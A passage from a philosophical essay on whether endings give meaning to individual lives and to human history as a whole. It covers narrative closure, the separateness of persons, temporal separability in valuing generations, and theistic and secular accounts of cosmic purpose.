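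He also denies that there are beginnings or endings in the events themselves. The first event in a story had causes of its own, and the last will have further effects. A writer who ends the story of a war with the peace treaty does so because the treaty settles the readers' feelings, even though the war's orphans and debts remain.

### Carroll on questions and answers

Carroll, whose account of closure Trisel borrows, thinks the feeling of finality at the end of a story comes from having its questions answered. In *Narrative Closure* (2007), he calls the most important questions "presiding macro-questions". In a detective novel, the presiding question is who committed the murder, and another might be whether the detective will save her marriage. Closure requires answers to the presiding questions and to any other large questions connected with them. Carroll therefore thinks the film *The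 Squid and the Whale* is blemished by its carelessness about what becomes of a character called Frankie.

Klauk, Köppe and Onea (2016), in *More on narrative closure*, take Carroll to mean that the feeling of finality depends on the reader's judgement that the plot has answered its main questions. That judgement can be mistaken. For example, a reader may finish a detective novel feeling satisfied, then realise the next day that the murderer's confession contradicts an alibi in chapter three. So a story can feel finished without having answered its questions, and readers can check whether it has.

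Carroll's account explains why the last chapter of a novel usually matters so much. The novelist chooses which questions to raise and often holds back the answers until the end. In a life, the main questions come from what the person is trying to do, and they can be answered at any point. The woman who found a treatment at 55 had her answer twenty years before she died. A biographer could end with the discovery and cover the gardening in a paragraph, but she would still have lived for twenty years after it.

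Historians face a similar choice. *Knowledge and Narrative* argues that the historian's thesis about the events gives a history its unity, with a beginning, a middle and an end. The ending that matters is the point where the historian's question is answered, so a historian of the Thirty Years War can stop in 1648, while a historian of German unification has to continue to 1871.

### Does the strength of the feeling show anything?

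Seachris, Velleman and Carroll explain why endings affect people. To conclude that endings are as important as they feel, we would also need a reason to trust the feeling. Some evidence suggests that we shouldn't always trust it. For example, people rated Jen's life lower when it had five extra pleasant years.

The story of Mitys raises a further doubt. If a court had convicted the murderer and executed him, the audience would have felt much the same satisfaction as when the statue fell on him. But only the court would have done justice, because a fair trial establishes who is guilty and punishes him for it, while the statue would have killed anyone standing there. An ending can therefore feel completely satisfying without having the value that people see in it.

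Dismissing the feelings altogether would be a mistake. Velleman thinks people sometimes mistake emotions for something else, not that emotions are illusions. Someone who grieves at the end of a long marriage may be responding correctly to what she has lost. We need to know whether there is still a reason for the response once we ignore the fact that the event came last.

Suppose a novelist finishes a book after working on it for twenty years. She might die the next day, or she might live contentedly for ten more years without writing anything. The finished book makes the twenty years of work worthwhile in both cases. If an event mattered more because it came last, finishing the book would do more for her life if she died the next day, and it is hard to see why it would. Finishing the book matters because it completes her work, whether or not her life ends at the same time.

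Someone who thinks the ending is special could reply that nothing is certain until a life is over. In those ten years, a fire might destroy every copy of the book, or she might come to think it was worthless. This uncertainty is probably what the Greek statesman Solon had in mind when he said that we should call no one happy until he is dead. It is a good reason to wait before judging a life, but not to give the last part more weight. If the book survives and she still values it, her final decade has left her achievement as it was.

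### Weak and strong closure

People who think endings are special can mean two different things. Kathy Behrendt, in *The Senses of an Ending*, describes the idea that the end of a life has a key role in its story by "securing or enhancing" its meaning or value. If the end only enhances the meaning, which is weak closure, a good ending adds to meaning the life already has. Under strong closure, the end secures the meaning, and the life would have had none without it.

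Strong closure is true of some things. "The doctor told her that the test was" gives no result until someone adds the last word. A mathematical proof without its final step does not prove its conclusion, and a tunnel that stops nine-tenths of the way through a mountain carries no traffic through it. *Whole Lives and Good Deaths* (Behrendt, 2014) discusses the view that a whole life can reasonably count as a single unit of meaning. If a life were a unit in the way a sentence is, its end might give meaning to everything before it.

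But even stories can mean something without a resolution. Carroll says that the film *Last Year at Marienbad* is no worse for lacking closure, and that its makers may have left its questions open to make a point. Velleman discusses Herodotus's tale of Psammenitus, a captured Egyptian king. The king watches in silence as his captors lead his daughter past as a slave and his son to execution, then breaks down when he sees an old servant among the prisoners. Herodotus does not explain why. Velleman says that, strictly speaking, this is not a story on his account, because it does not lead its audience to any particular feeling. Yet readers have found it absorbing for centuries, and writers from Montaigne onwards have suggested their own explanations, which they could not have done if the lack of an ending removed all meaning.

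Unfinished lives are a harder problem for strong closure. The chemist Rosalind Franklin, whose X-ray photographs had helped to reveal the structure of DNA, died of cancer in 1958, at 37, while she was working on the structure of the polio virus. Her death resolved nothing and interrupted work she wanted to finish. If meaning depended on closure, her life would have had no meaning, which is absurd. Weak closure gives a better answer. Her life was meaningful, and would probably have been more so if she had lived to complete the later work. Sudden deaths are also difficult for the narrative view. People cannot experience their own deaths as the endings of their stories, and *Learning to be Dead* argues that this becomes a real paradox for the view only when a death is sudden and unexpected.

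### Holding a life hostage to its end

In *Stories and Selves* (2024), Camp raises an objection that applies to people who are still alive. She criticises philosophers such as Alasdair MacIntyre and Marya Schechtman, who think that a person's identity depends on the story of her life. Camp argues that each event in a story gets its meaning from what it contributes to the ending, a feature she calls "retrospective necessity". If a person is the main character in a story that lasts her whole life, who she is now depends on an ending that hasn't happened. Camp says that this holds people hostage to the ends of their lives.

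Camp gives the example of meeting someone new. This must be the charming first meeting with the person you will marry if your life is a comedy, or the mistake that eventually ruins you if it is a tragedy. On the view she is attacking, the meeting has no settled meaning until you die. Until then you can only guess, and your guess gives you little help in deciding whether to call the person. Readers of a novel are in a better position, because they trust the author to have planned an ending that will make sense of the details. People who believe in a personal God may feel a similar trust about their own lives, but many people do not.

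Deciding on an ending in advance would remove the uncertainty, but Camp thinks it has its own dangers. A person who is sure how her story goes may stop noticing other things she could do, and so make the story come true. People who have survived rape or war may build a new story around what happened to them, often one where they blame themselves. Someone who has staked everything on one goal may decide he is a complete failure when he misses it, like Marlon Brando's character in *On the Waterfront*, who thinks he could have been a contender.

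Part of Camp's complaint is that the success of what we try to do depends on the future, which no sensible theory of meaning should deny. This is true of anyone who plants an orchard or starts a school, as it was of Alex with his drug.

The objection is much stronger against the idea that everything in a life depends on how it ends. If a nurse comforts a frightened patient tonight, she will still have comforted him even if she gives up nursing next month or her career ends in disgrace. Camp makes a similar point about how people understand themselves. Telling a story about their lives is only one way to do this. Someone can also think of herself as a mother or a philosophy professor, which is true of her now.

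This is enough to reject strong closure for whole lives, though strong closure remains true of the tunnel and the proof. It is not enough to reject weak closure. Under weak closure, an ending counts for more than the middle only when it decides something important that the middle left undecided. A terrible ending can take away some of a life's meaning by wasting years of effort, but it cannot take away the meaning of the parts that never depended on it.

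## Can a history made of many lives have a shape that matters?

When a bad ending wastes a person's years of effort, that same person bears the loss. Nobody is in that position in human history. If a woman's life improves, she experiences both the hard start and the good end, but nobody has lived through both the Stone Age and the twenty-first century.

Suppose two histories each consist of four generations of a million people and then end. For simplicity, assume that the same four million people would exist in either history and that everyone within a generation is equally well off. In the rising history, each person's well-being is 2 in the first generation, then 4, 6 and 8. In the falling history, it is 8, 6, 4 and 2. These are the numbers from lives A and B, but each now belongs to a different million people. Total well-being is 20 million in both histories.

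In the rising history, people in the first generation would each be 6 units worse off than in the other history, and people in the second would be 2 units worse off. People in the third would be 2 units better off, and those in the fourth 6. The gains and losses cancel, and nobody benefits from the order itself. Concern for equality or for the worst off doesn't favor either history, because each has one generation at each of the four levels. Anyone who looks only at how well off each person is, and gives everyone the same weight, has to rank the two histories equally.

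Many people will still prefer the rising history. Some of them are probably imagining a fifth generation that does even better, though both histories stop after the fourth.

### The separateness of persons

A benefit to one person does not compensate another for a harm. Philosophers call this the separateness of persons. A student who spends a miserable year revising is compensated when she enjoys the career she wanted, but a serf who starved in the Middle Ages is not compensated by her descendants' central heating. John Rawls and Robert Nozick made the point famous in the 1970s as an objection to utilitarianism, which they accused of treating a society as if it were one person trading off her own pains and pleasures.

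The objection applies to anyone who says that the prosperity of the fourth generation makes up for the poverty of the first. It also makes the equal totals less reassuring, since no single person enjoys the total of 20 million.

In *Aggregation within lives*, Temkin (2009) argues that the contrast between one life and many is less sharp than Rawls and Nozick led people to think. He suggests that simple addition sometimes fails within a single life too. For example, it is doubtful that any number of mild pleasures in old age could outweigh years of torture in youth, even though the same person has both. If so, some of the resistance to trading off one generation against another doesn't come from their being different people. Unlike the serf, though, a woman tortured in youth can at least be glad in old age of how her own life turned out.

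### Kant's puzzle

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant noticed the difficulty in 1784. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*, he argues that human reason develops slowly through history, and that this requires a just constitution within each state and lawful relations between states. He finds it strange that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones, and that only the last generations have the good fortune to "inhabit the building" that the others worked on.

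Kant argues that reason develops through trial, practice and instruction, and that a single person would have to live far too long to learn to use it fully. Each generation must therefore pass on what it has learned to the next, and the species can reach a perfection that no individual can. He adds that Nature seems to have cared more about people's self-esteem than their well-being, since it left them to produce everything good in their lives by their own efforts.

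Kant's argument explains why some generations have to come first, but it gives them no reason to be content. A labourer in an early generation could accept the argument and still object that the benefit goes to the species and not to him. Kant also assumes that the species is immortal although its members die. If it is not, it might end before the building is finished, and then the early generations would have toiled for an outcome that nobody enjoyed.

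### Valuing history one period at a time

One common way of valuing a history rules out most of what people might mean by its shape. In *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the philosopher Nick Beckstead describes dividing the future into long periods, giving each a value, and working out the value of the whole from those. Economists do much the same when they assess a policy year by year. The method relies on temporal separability, the assumption that the value of each period can be assessed independently of the others. For a history of four periods, it can be written as

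V = F(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄)

where v₁ depends only on who is alive in the first period and how well off they are, and likewise for the rest.

This assumption alone does not force a tie between the rising and falling histories. F could add up the periods and subtract a tenth of every fall. The rising history would then score 20 per head of a generation, while the falling one, with three falls of 2, would score 19.4. Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), uses a stronger principle called Period Independence, which says that what a period adds to the whole is largely unaffected by what happens in other periods. This rules out the penalty for falls. The rising history could then score higher only if later periods counted for more, which would mean that a person's well-being mattered more because she was born later.

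Even the weaker assumption implies that connections between periods can't affect how good a history is. Suppose the fourth generation reaches 8 because water flows through canals that the first three generations dug. In another history with the same numbers, the canals silt up, so the digging is wasted, and the fourth generation reaches 8 because it strikes oil. Each period has the same people with the same well-being in both histories, so anyone who accepts temporal separability has to call the histories equally good.

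There is a good reason to reject temporal separability that doesn't depend on stories. In *The value of living longer*, John Broome compares two populations in which exactly two people are alive at every moment, all equally well off. In one, each person lives twice as long as in the other. The two populations look identical at each moment, so separability implies that they are equally good, but most people think it is better to live longer. In a later talk, *Population, separability, and discounting*, Broome adds that judging each moment separately also misses inequality between whole lives. If half the population is always at level 1 and half at level 2, it matters whether the same people stay at level 1 for life or everyone moves from 1 to 2 as they age.

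One drawback of rejecting separability is that health officials could no longer give each year's national health a value and track it over time. Economists could no longer discount the future in the ordinary way, by reducing the value of later years, because those years would have no separate values to reduce. A planner might also need to know about the distant past, even the Bronze Age, to judge how good the next century would be.

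Broome gives up the separability of times, but this doesn't help anyone who wants history to have a shape, because he keeps the separability of lives. On his principle of personal good, how good a history is depends only on how well off the people in it are over their whole lives, and he defends the separability of lives on this basis in *Separability of Lives* (2004). He doesn't rely on narrative within a life either. According to a review of his book *Weighing Lives* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he takes a person's lifetime well-being to be the sum of her well-being at each time.

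One formula that Broome discusses shows how longevity can matter even if shape does not. It subtracts a fixed amount *n* from each person's lifetime well-being before adding the results together, so a life improves the world only if its well-being exceeds *n*. Over forty years, two people at a time living four years each makes 20 lives, while two at a time living two years each makes 40. If everyone has *w* units of well-being a year, the first population scores 80*w* − 20*n* and the second 80*w* − 40*n*, so the population with longer lives scores higher. But the rising and falling histories contain the same number of people, and both score 20 million minus 4 million times *n*. Broome wants to count only connections within individual lives, and no one in either history lives in more than one generation.

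### Is humanity's meaning a sum?

The meaning of a history might depend on its shape even if the well-being in it does not. Whether it does depends on what it is for humanity to have meaning. Trisel distinguishes two accounts. On *holism*, humanity as a group has a meaning of its own, which does not reduce to the meaning in its members' lives. On *individualism*, humanity's meaning is the sum of the meaning in individual lives, so humanity becomes more meaningful "from the bottom up" as more people make discoveries, raise children well or free others from tyranny.

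Trisel prefers individualism mainly because he finds holism obscure. If the group has a meaning of its own, someone must have given it that meaning or the group must have earned it. Earning it seems to require thinking and acting, which humanity as a whole doesn't do. In *How Human Life Could be Unintended but Meaningful*, Trisel (2017) borrows a distinction between organised groups such as committees, whose members cooperate towards a goal, and unorganised ones, whose members need not. He thinks humanity is at best an unorganised group, since people's goals often conflict.

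Trisel also imagines that a creator gives all human beings a task and makes it clear to them. A fifth of them work on it, and the rest watch television. He asks whether humanity would then be meaningful and, if not, whether 51 or 80 per cent would have been enough. He doubts that a holist could draw the line anywhere without being arbitrary. This is a problem for a holist who thinks that humanity either has meaning or lacks it. But a holist who thinks that group meaning comes in degrees could say that humanity has some, and would have more if more people worked on the task.

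Trisel's own account faces this difficulty too. He admits that it works only if human beings form a group and that group can have meaning. Otherwise the total would not be the group's meaning, just as the combined wealth of everyone in a region would not be a nation's wealth if there were no nations. He assumes that both conditions hold, but a critic who doubts that an unorganised group can have meaning of its own may doubt that it can have meaning at all.

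### Can anyone add up meaning?

For the sum to make sense, meaning must also be measurable and comparable between people. Baumann (2015), in *Meaningful and More Meaningful*, doubts that it is comparable enough. To him, neither Picasso's life nor Euclid's seems more meaningful than the other. Picasso's life was more meaningful than that of some good but lesser painter. If Picasso's and Euclid's lives were equally meaningful, Euclid's would have to be more meaningful than the lesser painter's too, but Baumann finds that comparison no easier to judge.

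Baumann explains this by saying that how strictly people use "equally meaningful" depends on whom they are comparing. He gives the example of three sticks that are 9.5, 8.8 and 8 inches long. Someone who ignores differences of less than an inch will say that the first is as long as the second and the second is as long as the third, but not that the first is as long as the third. Arithmetic can't be based on this kind of rough equality, and Baumann concludes that people should give up the idea of maximising meaning.

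The philosopher Thaddeus Metz replies in *Assessing Lives, Giving Supernaturalism Its Due, and Capturing Naturalism* (2015) that a good theory of meaning could settle such comparisons, much as chemistry can settle which of two rocks contains more gold, though he expects the results to be rough. Rough results may be enough for Trisel to say that curing cancer would make humanity more meaningful, but they would not give a precise total of the meaning in four million lives.

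Morioka (2015), in *Is Meaning in Life Comparable?*, makes a more radical objection. He thinks the most important question about meaning is the one a person asks in despair about her own life as it actually is, namely whether it has any meaning at all. On his view, only she can answer, and the answer is yes or no, so it makes no sense to rank her life against anyone else's. He thinks the life of Gelsomina, the unskilled circus performer in Fellini's film *La Strada*, can have meaning equal to that of a great public figure. Metz points out that calling two lives equal in meaning is itself a comparison. He adds that a father may ask the same despairing question about his children's lives, so its urgency does not show that people can ask it only about themselves.

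Trisel replies that people can be wrong about whether their lives have meaning, for instance because they don't know how much they have helped others. He is right, and this counts against making each person the sole judge of whether their life has meaning. He also notes that even if meaning didn't come in degrees, researchers could count how many people said their lives had it.

The order of the generations plays no part in this argument, whoever is right. If Trisel is right, a history in which the meaning in the average life rises from 2 to 4, 6 and 8 has the same total as one in which it falls from 8 to 6, 4 and 2. A count of the lives that have meaning would not depend on the order either. If Baumann or Morioka is right, there is no total, but that is no reason to think that the rising history has more meaning.

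How a history ends also makes no difference to the sum. Adding a fifth generation of a million people whose lives each have a meaning of 1 raises the total from 20 million to 21 million, however dismal an ending that generation gives the story. Trisel foresees a related objection, that his view favours creating billions of people with barely meaningful lives. He replies that so many people would wreck the biosphere. This is a practical reason not to create them, but it does not address the objection to the principle.

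This is awkward for Trisel, because he also thinks that coming to terms with human limits would give humanity closure and so add to its meaning. His own definition allows closure to add only what it adds to the lives of the people who achieve it. The total could be just as high if the second generation achieved closure and the last two generations just carried on. For the ending to matter more than that, he would have to change either how he calculates the total or what he includes in it.

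### Better, but better for nobody

The simplest change is to say that the rising history is better, though not better for anyone. Its order would then have impersonal value, meaning value that isn't a matter of anyone being better off. The idea is not absurd, since some people think the variety of living species is valuable in this way, apart from anything it does for humans or other animals.

But an upward slope is a poor candidate. Suppose the first generation in the rising history had a well-being of 1 instead of 2. A million people would be worse off and nobody would be better off, yet the climb to 8 would be steeper. Someone who values the slope for its own sake has to say that this change improves the history in one respect. She can add that the loss of well-being outweighs the improvement, but it is hard to see how the change improves the history at all.

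### Work that takes several generations

Achievements are a better candidate. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case of the disease occurred in Somalia in 1977. Getting rid of smallpox took several generations. The work had an order, because the campaign of the 1970s depended on the vaccine, and its outcome gave the earlier stages part of their point. Knutzen compares projects of this kind to a relay race.

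Trisel describes a disagreement about who deserves the credit for such things. Nicholas Rescher thinks that people working together achieve more than their separate achievements combined, so the moon landing was more than what each engineer and astronaut did. Methodological individualists would explain the landing entirely through what each person did. This disagreement matters less for the shape of history than it might seem, because even an individualist has to look beyond 1796 to know what Jenner achieved.

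Shared achievements are a limited source of shape. Trisel follows Gwen Bradford, who has written a book on achievement, in holding that an achievement can't be an accident. The people who dug the canals in the hope of bringing water meet this condition, but many of the toiling ancestors Kant describes do not. He says they laboured for later generations without intending to, and that vanity, greed and the love of power drove much of their progress. A warlord whose conquests happened to lead to a stable state centuries later did not share in the achievement of building it.

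The work against smallpox was a project of the scientists, vaccinators and officials who took part, not of everyone alive at the time. Such projects give a shape to many strands within human history, but history as a whole would have a shape only if enough of those strands shared an aim.

### What later generations can do for the dead

Someone who thinks the shape of history matters can also accept Trisel's sum but change what it includes. Susan B. Anthony campaigned for most of her life for American women's right to vote. She died in 1906, and the constitutional amendment guaranteeing that right came in 1920. If the amendment made her life more meaningful, then people who had never met her added to its meaning after she died.

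Hasko von Kriegstein, to whom Metz replies, treats the meaning in a single life much as Dorsey treats well-being, letting later events change what an earlier part is worth. Metz finds this promising for meaning that people gain after death. The same reasoning can apply to lives within a history. Suppose the lives of the first generation of canal-diggers would each have a meaning of 2 if the canals silted up, but 3 if the water flowed. The history in which the water flows then has a total of 21 million, and the one in which the fourth generation strikes oil has 20 million. No group needs a meaning of its own for this to be true, and the history in which the water flows is better for the diggers, at least if meaning is part of what makes a life good for the person who lives it.

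Broome calls a move like this dispersing a value. It takes a good that seems to belong to society and assigns it to individuals. Anyone can do this on paper by dividing up the good and giving each person a share, but the move is legitimate only if the good really is a good for each of those people. This is a fair test, and Anthony's case plausibly passes it, because she wanted women to vote and worked for decades to bring it about. Kraut would say it fails because she never experienced the success. But anyone who thinks Alex's life went worse because his drug caused birth defects should accept that Anthony's went better because women won the vote.

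Kant thought that people cannot be indifferent to even the most remote age their species will reach, especially when their own actions might bring a better one sooner. People who work for that better age have a stake in how history turns out, but others do not. Slaves were forced to dig many canals, and the water that later flowed through them fulfilled no aim of theirs. A child who died in the European famine of 1315 left no work for later generations to complete, and nothing they do can make her life go better.

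## Does a good ending require God or a cosmic purpose?

Later generations can do nothing for a child who died in the famine of 1315, but if she lives on after death, a God could still give her what the famine took away. Some religious thinkers hold that without God human history must end badly, however well its last generation lives.

William Lane Craig, an American philosopher and Christian theologian, argues in bethinking's *The Absurdity of Life Without God* that if there is no God, it makes no "ultimate" difference whether humanity, "a doomed race in a dying universe", ever existed. Without God, he says, every person dies for good, and eventually so does the human race. The stars burn out, and what is left of the universe drifts apart in the cold. The universe reaches the same lifeless state whatever anyone does. Craig says that the work of doctors who relieve pain and diplomats who make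 peace therefore matters only relative to other events, which also come to nothing.

Craig remembers reading H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* before he became a Christian. Wells's traveller goes far into the future and finds only lichen and moss under a gigantic red sun. "No, no!" Craig thought. "It can't end that way!" In *Why Depress People*, he says that he wants to motivate people to search for God. He does not treat his reaction as evidence that God exists, so an atheist could accept everything he says about a godless universe and despair, as the pessimistic naturalists do.

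Only part of Craig's case is about how history ends. He retells a science-fiction story about an astronaut stranded on a barren rock with a vial of poison and a vial of a potion for eternal life. The astronaut means to kill himself but drinks from the wrong vial and has to live pointlessly forever. Craig concludes that people need God as well as immortality. He also claims that without God there is no objective right or wrong and nobody made human beings for a purpose. Neither claim depends on whether humanity dies out.

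In Reasonable Faith's *Is Life Absurd without God?* (2010), a reader presents Craig with an argument by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. People often say that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel answers that, by the same reasoning, nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our present actions will not matter then. Craig responds that Nagel confuses being insignificant with making no difference. Nobody expects the distant future to make a difference to the present, he argues, because causes work only forwards. The present could have made a difference to the final state of the universe, but he holds that it makes none without God and immortality.

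Craig is right that the universe will reach the same final state whatever humans do. But if that is all he means by "makes no ultimate difference", he needs a reason to think that only the final state counts. He says it is ultimately insignificant who won the Second World War, yet it mattered to the prisoners whom the Allied armies freed from the camps. Craig says an atheist cannot reply that good triumphed over evil, because this assumes objective values, which he thinks require God. His argument from extinction therefore depends on his claim about values. Anyone who believes in objective values without God can say that the defeat of the Nazis mattered and that the death of the last star will not change this.

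A column in Scientific American accuses Craig of "Alvy's Error". The name comes from Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, in which the young Alvy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding, and his mother tells him that Brooklyn is not expanding. The column recommends judging human actions on a scale of days and years, not billions of years. That scale is sensible for decisions about homework, but it is less helpful for judging whether the whole of human history was worth having, because that history is much longer than a human lifetime.

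### Does whatever matters have to last?

Many people who reject Craig's view of value still feel drawn to his conclusion. Seachris attributes this to the staying-power intuition that what truly matters lasts. Hauskeller (2017), in *Joshua W. Seachris on Cosmic Futility and the importance of narrative endings*, notes that Seachris also mentions an opposing "scarcity intuition" that things are meaningful precisely because they will not last. For example, someone who travels to see the cherry blossom would not make the same effort for plastic flowers.

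Seachris thinks people want good things to last because they care so much about endings. Hauskeller wonders whether people instead care about endings because they want good things to last. After a good ending, nothing can happen to spoil the good in a story, and after a bad one, there is no hope of the good coming back. If Hauskeller is right, people mind the thought of extinction because it takes away things they value, and a more satisfying ending would not give those things back.

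People also describe a history that vanishes without trace as futile. Hauskeller points out that an action is futile only if it fails to achieve what the person was aiming at. He studied hard to become a decent philosopher, and if he became one, his studying was not futile, even if the solar system perishes in a few billion years. Seachris accepts this account of futility and says that life in a godless universe seems futile because people's deepest desires are for things they will not get in such a universe. Hauskeller doubts that people have these desires. He would like his family to remember him for a while, but he finds in himself no wish to affect anything billions of years from now.

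A 2024 post on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom argues that human extinction defeats any view on which the purpose of human life lies in a perfect future society. It mainly targets Simone Weil's claim that atheist materialists have to be revolutionaries, because they can find an absolute good on earth only by placing it in the future. The post replies that a just society might last a million years but would still end. It raises the same objection to the religious philosopher Richard Swinburne's suggestion that God left the universe half-finished so that generations of creatures could cooperate in perfecting it. If they cannot make it last, the post argues, they cannot make it perfect, and certainly not perfect enough to justify the deaths of children in fires and plagues.

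That last step does not follow, because something can be perfect for as long as it exists. But the post is right that a revolutionary who wants a society that never ends is attempting something impossible. Someone who wants to abolish child labour in her own country can succeed even if humanity later goes extinct. Extinction therefore makes some projects futile, but not everything people do.

People draw either a strong or a weak conclusion from the fact that nothing human will last. The strong conclusion is that nothing people did ever mattered. Trisel quotes Seachris's phrase for this, "it will be as if none of this ever happened". The weak conclusion is that what people did mattered less than it would have if its effects had lasted. Seachris tries to explain why these conclusions are tempting, but endorses neither.

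The strong conclusion applies to bad things as well as good ones. If a happy marriage never mattered because the universe will end, neither did the famine of 1315. The famine helps make people doubt whether history was worth having, but if it never mattered, it is no reason for doubt. Craig accepts something close to this when he says that, without God, nobody can condemn war or oppression as evil. He thinks atheists cannot live as though this were true, and he is surely right. An atheist can take that as evidence that the strong conclusion is false.

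The weak conclusion is more plausible. Hauskeller agrees that an improvement to the world is better if it lasts longer, but he thinks a temporary one is better than none. Clean water for a village for fifty years is less valuable than clean water for five hundred, but it is still very valuable. If extinction only makes such improvements less valuable, a godless history could still be good and end well.

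### How can a story end if the afterlife never stops?

On the supernaturalist view, history ends when God puts right what went wrong in it. Craig quotes Cardinal Newman, who said he thought he would go mad if he believed that God would never right the injustices of history in an afterlife. But on this view the saved live for ever, and it is not obvious how a story that never stops can have an ending.

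The difficulty comes from John Martin Fischer's work on narrative. The abstract of his *Free Will, Death, and Immortality* compares acting freely to writing a sentence in the story of one's life. In *Death, Immortality, and Meaning in Life* (2022), he accepts Velleman's view that a narrative in the strict sense explains a whole life, and each part of it, by how it ends. An endless life has no ending, so if God gives everyone eternal life, no one's life as a whole can be a narrative of this kind, and neither can the history of the people who live for ever.

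Seachris answers by distinguishing closure from termination. The life people worry about is what the book of Ecclesiastes calls life "under the sun", with its pain and hardship. That life ends, even though the people who lived it do not. Seachris compares this to "they lived happily ever after", which gives *Cinderella* an ending even though Cinderella is still alive.

Fischer does not think the difficulty shows that immortality would be bad. According to *Holism, Particularity, and the Vividness of Life* (Gorman 2022), Fischer suggests that an immortal person could think of her life as a series of novels with the same main character. Gorman doubts that this would work, because she would have to choose where each novel ended and could always change her mind. Seachris can avoid this objection because earthly life ends at death or the end of the world, so nobody has to choose where it stops.

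Another of Gorman's worries is harder for Seachris to answer. Gorman argues that no period in an endless life has a fixed significance, because a person could always take a longer view of her life and treat even a two-hundred-year project as a footnote. Eighty years on earth would be 8 per cent of her first thousand years and 0.008 per cent of her first million. Craig answers that people's free choices on earth determine their eternal destiny. If so, nobody can dismiss earthly life as a footnote. But it would then matter as a beginning, because of what it leads to, rather than as a completed story.

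Atheists can also hope for closure without termination. If the conflicts of history can end while people go on living, human beings could in principle end some of them before dying out, as they ended smallpox. But an atheist cannot promise closure for the dead. Even if nobody ever starves again, a child who starved in the famine of 1315 will never know it and will never get her life back. Only an afterlife could change that. This is the best reason to think that a history with God could end better than any history without one. It does not show that a history without God has to end badly, since a trial that convicts a murderer can end well even though it does not bring back the victim.

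An afterlife doesn't guarantee a good ending either. If some people's choices lead them to damnation, their stories reach a resolution nobody would want, and human history ends well for some people and terribly for others.

### Purposes without a personal God

Some philosophers think the universe or its history has a purpose that does not depend on the personal God of Christianity. Whether such a purpose could save human history from a bad ending depends on what part, if any, humanity's end plays in that purpose.

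In his lectures on the philosophy of history in the 1820s, G. W. F. Hegel described world history as progress in the consciousness of freedom. In the ancient despotisms of Asia, he claimed, people knew only that one person, the ruler, was free. The Greeks and Romans knew that some people were free, and they kept slaves. The Christian peoples of northern Europe came to understand that everyone is free simply by being human. Hegel thought that a single reason or spirit develops through these changes, though scholars disagree about how closely this spirit resembles God.

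Hegel's history has an ending in the sense of a telos, a goal that people can reach and then carry on living. An asteroid that killed everyone in 400 BC would have stopped history before it reached that goal. If the asteroid struck long after everyone had understood that they were free, history would still have reached its goal, but nobody would be left to be free or to know it. Whether this would be a bad ending on Hegel's view depends on whether the purpose of history is to reach that understanding or to keep it. Hegel compared history to a slaughter-bench on which the happiness of peoples had been sacrificed, and in his account, as in Kant's, the victims do not benefit from the progress that follows.

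Nagel rejects both theism and the standard scientific picture of a purposeless nature. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he suggested that some laws of nature may favour the development of life, consciousness and reason, although nobody designed them to. If he is right, human beings are not just an accident. Such laws would help to explain why minds appeared, but they need not imply that minds will last. Even if humanity died out next year, it would still be true that the universe had tended to produce creatures who could think.

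Philip Goff argues for a secular cosmic purpose in *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023). According to the book's review in Foreword Reviews, he thinks a truly meaningful life depends on a purpose outside oneself. The review finds his most convincing evidence in the fine-tuning of the physical constants, some of which could not have been slightly different without making life impossible. Even if fine-tuning points to a purpose, it is evidence about how the universe began. We cannot learn from it what human beings should have done by the time they die out, and it gives us no reason to expect the universe to keep them alive.

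It is also unclear how a cosmic purpose would make human lives more meaningful. APA Blog's *Would Our Lives Be More Meaningful if the Universe Had a Purpose* (2024) considers the idea that a larger purpose gives a larger impact to everyone who contributes to it. The universe's purpose would in one sense be the largest, but the post questions why having it to aim at would change the causal impact of what anyone does. A woman who mends a village's only pump may contribute far more to its water supply than she ever could to the purpose of the universe.

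A follow-up post, APA Blog's *Cosmic Purpose, Creation and Individual Meaning*, describes taking part in a cosmic plan as a different source of meaning. Someone with a small part in an orchestra can value belonging to it even though the concert would have gone ahead without her. This is a better defence of Goff, and it would give humanity's ending some importance, because if human beings had a part to play, it would be better for them to finish it before they died out. But people value taking part in an orchestra because the music is good, and a cosmic plan would have to be good too, as Ayer said of divine plans.

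Tim Mulgan thinks the universe has a purpose, but one that has nothing to do with human beings. "The universe is about something, but it is not about us," he writes in LSE's *What If God Is Just Not That Into You?*. He calls this view ananthropocentric purposivism. According to the abstract of his book, *Purpose in the universe*, he uses traditional arguments for God, such as the need for a cause of the universe, to defend the cosmic purpose, and atheist arguments to show that humans are irrelevant to it. A recommendation on Five Books illustrates the atheist side by saying that people suffer so much because the cosmic purpose does not include caring about them. It adds that Mulgan sees humans as an accidental by-product on the way to a greater form of life and intelligence. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Purpose in the Universe* states the central claim more cautiously, saying only that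 the purpose exists and humans are irrelevant to it.

On Mulgan's view, then, human extinction would neither help nor hinder the purpose of the universe. People could still have good reasons to care how humanity ends, because Mulgan also believes in objective values. According to *Review of 'Purpose in the Universe'* in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, he combines them with a utilitarian ethics that gives great weight to suffering. By that standard, a painless end would be better than a painful one.

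### Is it good to have a purpose that someone else assigned?

Kurt Baier objected in a 1957 lecture that having a purpose assigned by God would be demeaning. He thought a party guest who asked a waiter "What are you for?" would be treating him as a gadget, a domestic animal or perhaps a slave. People have purposes of their own, and a creator who made them to serve his purposes would not respect this.

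The objection works well against a creator who makes people for his own convenience. In Nagel's extreme case, we learn that other creatures developed the human race as food. He gives two reasons why this would not make our lives meaningful. We would still not know whether those creatures' lives had any significance, and even if being eaten made our lives meaningful to them, it is not clear how it would make our lives meaningful to us.

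Craig replies that Nagel's example shows only that the purpose must be worthy. He thinks God made human beings to know and love God, and that this is the greatest fulfilment they could have. This weakens Baier's objection too. Parents who bring up a child to be kind have given her an aim she did not choose, but they have not treated her as a gadget, because kindness is good for her and she can come to care about it for herself.

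But the reply depends mostly on the purpose being worthwhile. Craig's correspondent imagines a bored God who created human beings to watch them slaughter one another, and says he would defy such a God by promoting peace. Craig answers that this God is impossible, because God is essentially kind and just. If the purpose is worth having because it is kind and just, an atheist can ask why people could not pursue kindness and justice without it. Craig would say that objective goodness does not exist without God, a claim his argument from extinction also depended on.

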